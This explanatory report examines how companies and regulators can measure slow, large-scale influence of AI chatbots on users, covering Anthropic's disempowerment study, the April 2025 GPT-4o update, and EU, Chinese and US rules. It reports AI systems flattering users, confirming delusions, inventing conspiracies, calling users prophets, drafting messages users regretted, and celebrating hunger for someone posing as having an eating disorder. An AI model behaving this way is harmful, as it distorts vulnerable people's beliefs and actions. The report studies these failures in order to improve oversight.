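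| Finding | Share of conversations | Daily number if a chatbot has 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user's actions were actually distorted | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The first two daily numbers are the researchers' own, and the other two come from the same arithmetic. They depend on Claude's rates holding for another chatbot, which is uncertain because products differ in their models and users.

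In the severe cases, Claude typically confirmed what the user already suspected. Less often, it invented facts. It told some users that strangers were conspiring against them, and others that they were prophets. The users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the claims usually grew during the conversation. In cases of distorted action, people sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study found no sign that Claude had actually distorted anyone's value judgements, though people may not notice such a change or mention it to a chatbot.

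The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the share was below 1%. A company that monitored only the overall rate could miss a serious deterioration in relationship advice, or mistake an increase in programming use for an improvement.

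The ratings are only moderately reliable. The researchers compared them with 350 ratings that one person had made of 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the filter had wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations in which the potential or a risk-increasing circumstance was moderate or severe. The judge and the assistant were also both Claude models. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, the judge may have missed some of the flattery it was supposed to find.

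### Why rare events are hard to count

When an event is rare, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. As an illustration, suppose that exactly 0.076% of conversations are severe, and that a classifier finds 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). Among 1.5 million conversations there would be 1,140 severe ones, and the classifier would find 1,026. But it would also flag about 1,499 harmless conversations, so only 41% of its alarms would be right. In general, if p is the true share of severe conversations, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is

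ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The result depends heavily on the specificity, as this table shows for the same prevalence and sensitivity.

| Specificity | Share of alarms that are right | Share of all conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 1.07% |
| 99.9% | 41% | 0.17% |
| 99.99% | 87% | 0.08% |

These figures are not estimates for Sharma and colleagues' classifier, which flagged only 0.076% of conversations as severe. Its false alarms cannot have exceeded that share, but if it wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless conversations and found 90% of the severe ones, the true rate would be about 0.05%. Sampling error is much smaller, at about 0.004 percentage points either way. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to check about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms, so checking 50 is not enough. The researchers caution against treating their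 rates as precise.

Comparing one week with another is easier if the classifier makes the same errors in both. With 1.5 million conversations from each week, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12% in severe cases, from 0.076% to 0.085% of conversations. No outside survey could detect a change nearly this small. However, a new model may write in a different style, which could change the classifier's error rate just as the behaviour being measured changes.

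### Following people as well as conversations

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to studying single conversations, so they could not tell how many people were affected. If there were 76,000 severe conversations a day, those could involve the same 76,000 people every day, or nearly 28 million different people over a year. The first case would call for intensive help for a small group, and the second would call for a change to the product.

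Reading conversations one at a time also hides gradual influence, because a rater who doesn't see what repeats across them might judge each one harmless or mildly sycophantic.

For the same reason, the study provides better evidence of potential distortion than of actual effects. Sharma and colleagues could identify an actual distortion only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. They regard their figures for actual distortion as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot. That seems plausible, although false alarms would inflate the figures. The study also has no control group, so it cannot show whether a user who left a conversation believing in a conspiracy would have believed in it anyway or found encouragement elsewhere.

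A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by following individuals and including a control group. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems and reported each week whether they preferred advice from AI or from people. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and people who talk to a chatbot for a study may behave differently from those who turn to one in a crisis.

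Companies could combine the two approaches by following users who agree to it. Anthropic already tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use and compare their answers over time. Such data could show whether users' views change along with their use, though the volunteers may not be typical users.

### The rise in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not sample those from a year earlier. They instead used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. In a sample of more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

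The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the share grew over several months instead of jumping on the release date. People were also discussing more personal topics, but this explains only part of the increase, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate their conversations.

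Better models alone could even have produced a rise, by giving people fewer reasons to complain about other things. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model halves the complaints, the same 20 conversations are now out of 750, and their share rises from 2% to 2.7%. A random sample of all conversations, kept from every month, would have avoided this distortion. A regulator who wants to study trends therefore needs companies to start keeping such samples before anyone suspects a problem.

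### When users approve of the fault

Companies also monitor their products by asking users whether they liked an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret. A company that relied on ratings would learn about actions that users regretted, but might count a conversation as a success if the user had adopted a false belief and still held it.

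Developers often train assistants using a "preference model", which predicts which answers people will like. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. When it chose the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt, such replies became neither much rarer nor much more common. The model did not correct the behaviour, but it also did not reward it as strongly as the raw ratings suggested it might.

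### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how user approval can mislead a company that has plenty of data. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model, then a standard part of ChatGPT. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

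OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in a live comparison (an A/B test) and seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, however, and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results despite its testers' unease, and released the update.

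OpenAI later concluded that the problem probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the influence of the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI also used user approval to decide whether the model was ready, a larger live comparison would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

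Users quickly noticed a problem with ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. The blogger Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the model's behaviour. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had also concluded from its own monitoring, which included user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

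Users noticed the flattery quickly because the change was sudden and, in many conversations, absurd. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery through twenty small updates, users would have had no obvious point of comparison, and each live comparison might have shown that they slightly preferred the newer version. Like most participants in the writing-assistant experiments, they might not have noticed any influence.

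OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and the release notes had too little detail about what had changed. It now promises to announce even subtle updates, so outside testers would know when to repeat their tests. Outsiders can check whether the announcements appear, but they cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has ever held back a popular model because a tester found it slightly off.

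### Figures on distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite for that month, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people belong to more than one group.

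The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in crisis, and the figures include no comparison with similar people who do not use ChatGPT. They also depend on what is counted. Signs of emotional attachment appear in 0.03% of messages but among 0.15% of weekly users, so a company can make the same problem look five times smaller by reporting messages instead of users. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, and that a system that finds most cases will also raise some false alarms.

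OpenAI also compared two versions of GPT-5, dated 15 August and 3 October 2025 in its technical addendum. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 50% to 97%. For conversations about other mental health problems, it rose from 27% to 92%. The behaviour of a widely used model therefore changed a great deal in seven weeks.

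It is less clear how much users benefited, and no figure shows whether they became less isolated. OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to follow them and then scored it against them, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Mental health specialists rated a different set of replies and found that the model gave 42% fewer undesirable ones about emotional reliance than GPT-4o did, though the specialists agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

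OpenAI has also begun to look for dangers that emerge only over time. It says it gives ChatGPT "safety summaries" that help the chatbot recognise such risks, but this work covers only self-harm and harm to others, not gradual changes in a person's political or moral views.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. That would be about 25 conversations even if the whole sample were American. Faulty voting recommendations like those the Dutch regulator found would therefore reach few Claude users directly. A political lean in Claude's answers would have more opportunities to influence people in the far larger number of conversations about candidates and policies. The published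 excerpt of usage figures counts these conversations but does not measure whether Claude's answers changed anyone's mind.

### Who should examine the conversations

Companies have reasons not to examine closely how their products influence users. A finding that a popular feature misleads people could lead to bad publicity, lawsuits or an expensive redesign, and the feature may be popular because it flatters its users. Tamkin and colleagues add that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, since rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Unless the law requires disclosure, companies choose what to measure and whether to share the results.

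Some companies publish unflattering findings. Anthropic employees and two outside researchers reported the rise in disempowerment potential, and published their classification instructions so that others could use them. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers. These disclosures make it harder to argue that internal research is merely publicity, but outsiders still cannot tell how many other studies remain unpublished, or repeat the Anthropic analysis on the same conversations.

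Giving outsiders the conversations would solve that problem but put users at serious risk. The most informative conversations are often those in which people describe abuse, illness or suicidal thoughts. If users knew that officials or academics might read these conversations, they might stop asking for help or disguise what they meant, which would harm them and make the data less useful. Releasing only summaries reduces this danger but does not remove it. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) show in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries from systems like Clio can still leak private details, and they doubt that Anthropic's 2026 privacy audit settles the matter.

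A compromise is to let outsiders choose the questions while the company handles the conversations. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and received summaries to analyse independently. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after. But the researchers still relied on Anthropic for their data. The company paid for the runs, excluded business customers and reviewed every group of conversations before sharing the results.

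Companies can give outsiders closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact customer data and some other confidential material. The arrangement covers the risks of advanced models and the company's safety practices, but a regulator could place inspectors inside a company in the same way to study how its AI systems influence users.

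Such a regulator could fix the question, the sampling method and the publication date before the company runs the analysis. It could also mix in invented conversations to check the classifier. To measure gradual change, it would still need a comparison group and users who agree to let researchers follow them for months. The company would still control the database, so an inspector would have to watch it draw the sample.

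## What the law lets regulators see

An inspector needs a legal right to watch a company draw a sample. Whether that right exists depends on which systems the law covers, what companies must disclose, and whether the law applies to effects that are lawful, unintended and gradual. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates social networks, marketplaces, search engines and other online services, comes closest to covering such effects. In August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier.

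### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first such designation for an AI chatbot. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI later reported 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, 54% more than a year earlier.

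These counts show how many people a service reaches but reveal little about how much they use it. Someone who searched once in a month counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day. The threshold also applies to the whole EU, so a chatbot used by everyone in the Netherlands and nobody elsewhere would fall well below it. The DSA counts the users of a service, not of the model behind it. If ten apps with 10 million users each ran on the same model, that model could reach 100 million people without any of the apps crossing the threshold.

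A service that crosses the threshold must also be of a kind that the law covers. TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that officials would decide this "case-by-case" for language models. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, which includes ChatGPT's prose answers as well as lists of links. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

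Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this reading six months earlier, saying that the law should look at what a service does for its users. Others thought this reading stretched the category. Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

### The doubt over ordinary chat

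Barata's objection matters because influence can build up in conversations that involve no search, such as when someone asks for help editing a post or asks who is to blame for a quarrel. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If the new duties covered only those queries, more than half of ChatGPT's use could fall outside them, including most of the conversations in which the April 2025 update flattered people.

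Lorente and Gardhouse want the duties to cover all of ChatGPT, including answers it gives without searching. They argue that a model's stored knowledge works much like a search engine's index, since both let people ask open questions and get information that came from the web. ChatGPT also starts searches automatically, which makes it hard to separate users of the search function from other users. Their argument is strong for factual questions but weaker for editing or personal advice, where the user isn't looking for anything on the web. They also concede that once a model has been trained on a text, nobody can trace the information back to its source.

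They also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, the DSA's category for services that store users' content and distribute it to the public. Paying customers can build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them for any registered user to find. Private conversations do not meet this definition, because OpenAI does not make them public. Other scholars whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite doubt that chatbots even count as storage services, because the model, not the user, writes the answers.

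A simpler argument for including ordinary chat relies on Article 34 of the DSA, which covers risks from a service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function is a related system. This seems the best of the arguments, since a lean in the model could affect its answers whether or not it searches the web first. But Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which is a precedent for a narrower reading. MLex reports that members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

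### What OpenAI will have to disclose

OpenAI's deadline for meeting the new duties is January 2027, according to the European Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA gives a company four months from the day it receives its notification. News reports disagree about the date. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November 2026, but also says that the company has four months, which would end in late December. So far OpenAI has published the new user count, a contact point for authorities and a form for reporting illegal content, but the DSA's general duties required these regardless of the designation.

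From January, OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's systemic risks at least once a year. Article 34 of the DSA lists the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; negative effects on elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being. These effects may be "actual or foreseeable" and need not be intended. The DSA's preamble also directs companies to consider lawful information that contributes to these risks. On paper, the law can therefore cover a political lean that builds up over years through individually acceptable answers.

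Lorente and Gardhouse describe a gradual effect of this kind. A search engine shows several sources and a social network shows several opinions, but ChatGPT gives one coherent answer, which may over time weaken people's habit of comparing and checking. They present this as a risk to assess, but do not measure it. Other gradual changes fit the list less well. If ChatGPT made everyone's prose more alike, or steered beginners towards one programming language, it would be hard to say which listed harm had occurred.

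OpenAI must also assess the risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. This requirement probably would not have applied to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle. If an assessment finds a risk, Article 35 requires OpenAI to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. The company has considerable freedom to choose those measures, so it could retrain the model and report better test scores without finding out whether its users are better off.

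### What risk reports and audits reveal in practice

Companies that the Commission designated earlier have now published several years of such reports. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most firms now discuss generative AI throughout their assessments. Google added the risks of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots and using AI when thinking about suicide. X acknowledged the risk of sexual images made without people's consent but referred mostly to images made elsewhere, even though its own chatbot, Grok, is under investigation for generating them.

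The reports are also poor at showing change over time, which is what regulators most need to see when an effect is gradual. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one document that was 45% shorter, and changed how it ranks risks. Others, including TikTok and Bing, changed their measures in ways that make it hard to compare results from year to year. If a company rated its influence on elections as medium in 2027 and low in 2028, a reader would have to work out whether the influence had fallen or the scale had changed.

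Article 37 requires an annual audit by an outside firm, which the audited company pays. Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as very low, but its auditor found that it had not shown its safeguards to be effective. However, auditors mainly check whether a company has met its legal duties, and Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not establish whether users are safe. Many auditors also declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, saying they could not see all the evidence. KPMG did so for TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the retailer Shein. The public may therefore learn least from audits about the areas of greatest concern.

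The public may also wait a long time for these assessments. The Commission made its first designations in April 2023, and the first risk assessments and audits appeared about 19 months later, in late 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first assessment would become public in the spring of 2028, though the Commission will see it much earlier.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers, outsiders whom a national regulator has approved, request a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or to assess the company's measures against them. Researchers in most of the world lack this right. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could study ChatGPT's political leanings in the same way.

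The 2025 EU rules implementing this right mention A/B test results among the data researchers might request. These could include a comparison between users who received a new version of ChatGPT and users who did not. Outside studies cannot produce such a comparison, but researchers can only request data that already exist. Article 40 does not require OpenAI to withhold a feature from a control group, or to ask the two groups about their opinions, if it has not already done so. The company can also ask for a request to be changed if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

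A separate right gives researchers access, without vetting, to data that anyone can see on a service. This is valuable for studying a social network, where posts and reactions are public. But nearly everything on ChatGPT happens in private conversations, so there the right covers little beyond custom GPTs and whatever users have chosen to share.

The Commission's own powers go further. It can demand information, inspect a company's premises, and order the company to explain its databases and algorithms and to keep documents. It can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. An official who suspected a slow change in ChatGPT's answers could order OpenAI to preserve the relevant records from then on. But the official would first need to know what to look for, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that the Commission will have to develop new expertise and methods for this kind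 of service.

### Reach and capability in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It covers OpenAI's general-purpose models, while the DSA covers ChatGPT as a service, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. Both laws use the term systemic risk, but the AI Act ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

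In practice, computing power is the usual trigger. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its number of registered users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the law presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. Counting a model's users helps with the case of ten apps that share one model, which the DSA would miss.

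A definition based on advanced capabilities suits the risk of novel weapons better than the risk of political influence. Only a very capable model is likely to give much help with a novel weapon, but a cheap, mediocre model can have a political lean and hundreds of millions of users. The Commission would need to use its discretion under Annex XIII to cover such a model, and it might have to argue that the model's influence comes from its capabilities.

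Developers of designated models must document them, evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks. The Commission can demand the documents and evaluate a model itself, through a technical interface or the source code. This would let officials test for leans with far better access than the Dutch regulator had when it tested chatbots as voting advisers. They would still learn only about the model, not what happened to the people who used it.

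A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks they should always assess, and defines it as enabling the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs. The definition is relevant here because it mentions long conversations and people who are unlikely to notice the influence. But "strategic" suggests that somebody is pursuing a goal, so a slant that a model absorbed from its training data would fit the definition awkwardly, even if it changed more minds than a deliberate campaign.

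### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems and has applied since February 2025. It covers systems whose "objective" or "effect" is to materially distort people's behaviour, so a company cannot defend itself simply by denying intent. According to the preamble, harm may accumulate over time. In its guidelines, the Commission also accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it, for instance by learning what human raters approve of.

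The other conditions are harder to meet. The system must use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

The biased writing assistant that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested shows how hard the ban's conditions are to meet. A regulator could argue that its suggestions were deceptive, because the researchers had planted the bias and hidden it. But the experiment measured opinions, and an opinion about standardised tests is neither a decision nor a significant harm. An ordinary assistant with a weaker, accidental bias would be even less likely to fall under the ban. The chatbots that gave Dutch voters bad advice would also be less likely to fall under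 it, because their recommendations were mistaken but made openly.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. The makers of these systems must collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime, and the organisations that use them must keep automatic logs for at least six months. A regulator could use these logs to see how one employer's tool behaved from month to month. To find applicants whom every employer rejected, the regulator would also need to link different employers' records, and these duties don't require anyone to do that.

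These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of them to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The delay gives employers another 16 months to build their routines around the tools, and researchers will have no official records from that period to use as a baseline.

General-purpose assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk category because it depends on a system's intended purpose. The category includes systems "intended to be used" to influence how people vote, and a general-purpose chatbot has no such purpose, even if it answers questions about how to vote and far more voters consult it.

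### Harm without an incident

Rules on reporting serious incidents cover both high-risk systems and the most advanced models. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The maker of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

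Doctors' reports work when a harm is rare without the product. Suppose an illness normally affects 1 person in 10,000, and a drug raises the rate to 10 in 10,000. The drug then causes nine in ten cases among people who take it, so a doctor who reports a case as drug-related is probably right, and a few dozen reports are enough to alert regulators.

Suppose instead that a chatbot with 185.6 million users raises the share who hold some mistaken belief from 50% to 51%, and changes nobody's mind in the other direction. Nearly 1.9 million people would have changed their minds. But of every 51 users who hold the belief, 50 would have held it anyway, so the chance that the chatbot is responsible in any one case is about 2%. Nobody could call that reasonably likely, so no report would be due.

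If use of a system multiplies the frequency of an outcome by k, the share of cases among users that it caused is (k − 1)/k. Incident reporting works only when this share is large, and it tends to be small for accumulated influence, which affects common things such as opinions, loneliness and career choices. Requiring more reports wouldn't help, because a thousand reports that each have a 2% chance of being right would look much like a thousand reports of cases the system didn't cause. Only a comparison between users and non-users, or between versions of a system, can reveal the effect.

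Reporting is still useful. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person can leave a record that connects it to the harm, and several reports of such cases may lead investigators to a wider pattern of flattery. But regulators should not take a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is changing.

### China and the United States

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address gradual effects more directly. They cover products that imitate a person's character and form emotional bonds with users, such as AI companions. The draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 required providers to carry out a security assessment and report it to the authorities once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Relative to population, the monthly figure is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

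The draft assessment covered the number of users, their ages and how long they used the service. The European user counts do not measure intensity of use. The draft also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and barred companies from making addiction or control of users' minds a design goal. That ban does not cover accidental effects, but the duty to watch for dependence does. An ordinary writing assistant would probably fall outside the rules, even if it slanted millions of posts, because it does not form emotional bonds with users.

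The United States has no equivalent law at national level, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has broad power to collect information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions without first suspecting them of breaking the law, and regardless of how many users they have. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they profit from engagement and how they test and monitor for harm before and after release. These questions can reveal what a company has measured, but the answers can take years to reach the public. The FTC began an earlier 6(b) study, on social media and video services, in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

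To act on what it finds, the FTC generally has to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so American law already allows for harm that adds up across users. But the statement ordinarily excludes emotional and other subjective harms. The FTC would therefore have a plausible case over a chatbot that led millions of people to buy slightly worse insurance, but not over one that changed their political views.

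In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Press reports describe the investigation as an inquiry into AI safety. It may or may not cover the slow effects of ordinary use.

### The Swedish argument about a blind spot

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues that European law was not designed for effects like these. In its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), the analyst Heidi Lund describes risks that arise when millions of people repeatedly use lawful products. Each design decision may comply with every rule, while together the decisions change what a population sees, believes and buys. Lund divides these risks into informational ones, such as the spread of misleading content; cognitive ones, which concern how people interpret information; and behavioural ones, such as dependence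 and steered choices. EU law mostly addresses defective products and violations of individual rights, so it has no explicit aim of protecting society from the combined effects of lawful products.

The argument fits the AI Act well, as the Act's ban on manipulation and its incident reports show. It is less convincing about the DSA, because the DSA's list of systemic risks includes lawful, unintended effects on public debate. Lund herself notes that under the DSA's size threshold, scale is a reason for stricter rules. The DSA lacks a method for measuring these effects on public debate, and Lund recommends that regulators spell out how its risk assessments should deal with influence on behaviour. She also calls for better access to data and proposes no new law.

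Lund answers the objection that oversight would stifle innovation by noting that companies must assess medicines, food additives and financial products before sale and monitor them afterwards. The comparison supports monitoring in general but is less useful for deciding what to monitor, because drug trials have outcomes, such as death or recovery, that nearly everyone judges the same way.

She cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the American elections of 2010 as evidence that algorithms can change behaviour on a large scale. Facebook showed most of them a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had voted, and withheld it from a control group of about 600,000. The researchers estimated that the message produced some 340,000 additional votes. Because this was a deliberate appeal by a social network, it is little evidence of what an assistant's unintended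 leanings do. But it shows that a company can use a control group large enough to detect an effect of well under one percentage point, though no law described here would require one.

Some of Lund's analysis is dated because she assumes that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone, which is less true of assistants that remember earlier conversations. She also admits that the evidence for filter bubbles, one of her main examples, is disputed, and that nobody has measured the effects on trade that concern her agency.

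### What governments could ask for

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make a more practical proposal in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They list data that governments could request from AI companies, with the use and drawback of each. Some items describe how widely a model has spread, such as its number of users, its total output, and its use by industry and region. Others describe what people do with it, including the purposes of their requests and anonymised conversations from users who consent. The list also includes misuse statistics and incident reports.

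Their main point is that these data are more useful in combination. Figures by industry might show that a few systems screen job applications across many companies, which would help investigators decide where to look for shared errors. Investigators could also compare figures by region with local employment statistics. A record of outages, which Stein and colleagues want because downtime can harm people who rely on a service, would also help researchers who use outages as natural experiments.

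Data on use by industry would be particularly useful because no EU law requires companies to report it for general-purpose models. It would also be easy to collect, since the companies that host models already know how much each customer uses. The data would still be imperfect, because a customer that resells the model may have clients in every industry, and hosts can't count the use of openly published models that people run on their own machines.

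The list omits two things that a study of gradual influence would need: a dated record of every change to the product, including its standing instructions, and the results of any comparison with a control group. Without the record, a researcher cannot connect a shift in behaviour to an update. Stein and colleagues say that combining their data would allow causal conclusions, but regional figures alone rarely do, because regions that adopt AI early also tend to be richer, younger and more urban.

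Governments could start by asking companies to cooperate voluntarily, which is quick and flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that the most willing companies would then supply most of the data. They point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model for compulsory requests, since it lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. Companies that refuse risk a fine. They also have less reason to slant their answers than they would with a regulator, because the statistics office does not regulate their products, though Stein and colleagues do not discuss this advantage.

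### Privacy, cost and the state's interest in opinion

All of this monitoring involves information that people and companies have reasons to keep private. Stein and colleagues propose using only conversations that users donate, or analysing conversations with methods that protect privacy. Donated conversations are a biased sample, because people with the most to hide will decline, and the attack on Clio-like systems showed that even summaries can leak private details. But a regulator can do much of its work without conversations, using user counts, version histories and the average results of a holdout, which contain almost nothing about any individual.

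OpenAI can afford an annual audit, but a start-up might not be able to, which is one reason to use a threshold. Who pays also affects quality. Stein and colleagues cite research on medicines which suggests that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, and DSA auditors are paid by the firms they audit. Companies in the DSA's top tier also pay towards the Commission's supervision, but the law caps this fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a popular AI company that makes a loss may contribute nothing. A regulator would avoid both problems by appointing the auditors itself and charging companies by number of users.

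Companies may also object that figures by industry would show rivals where to find customers. Giving the detailed figures to the regulator and publishing only totals would address this. Stein and colleagues warn against complete secrecy, though, because regulators who promise it have sometimes put commercial interests ahead of public safety.

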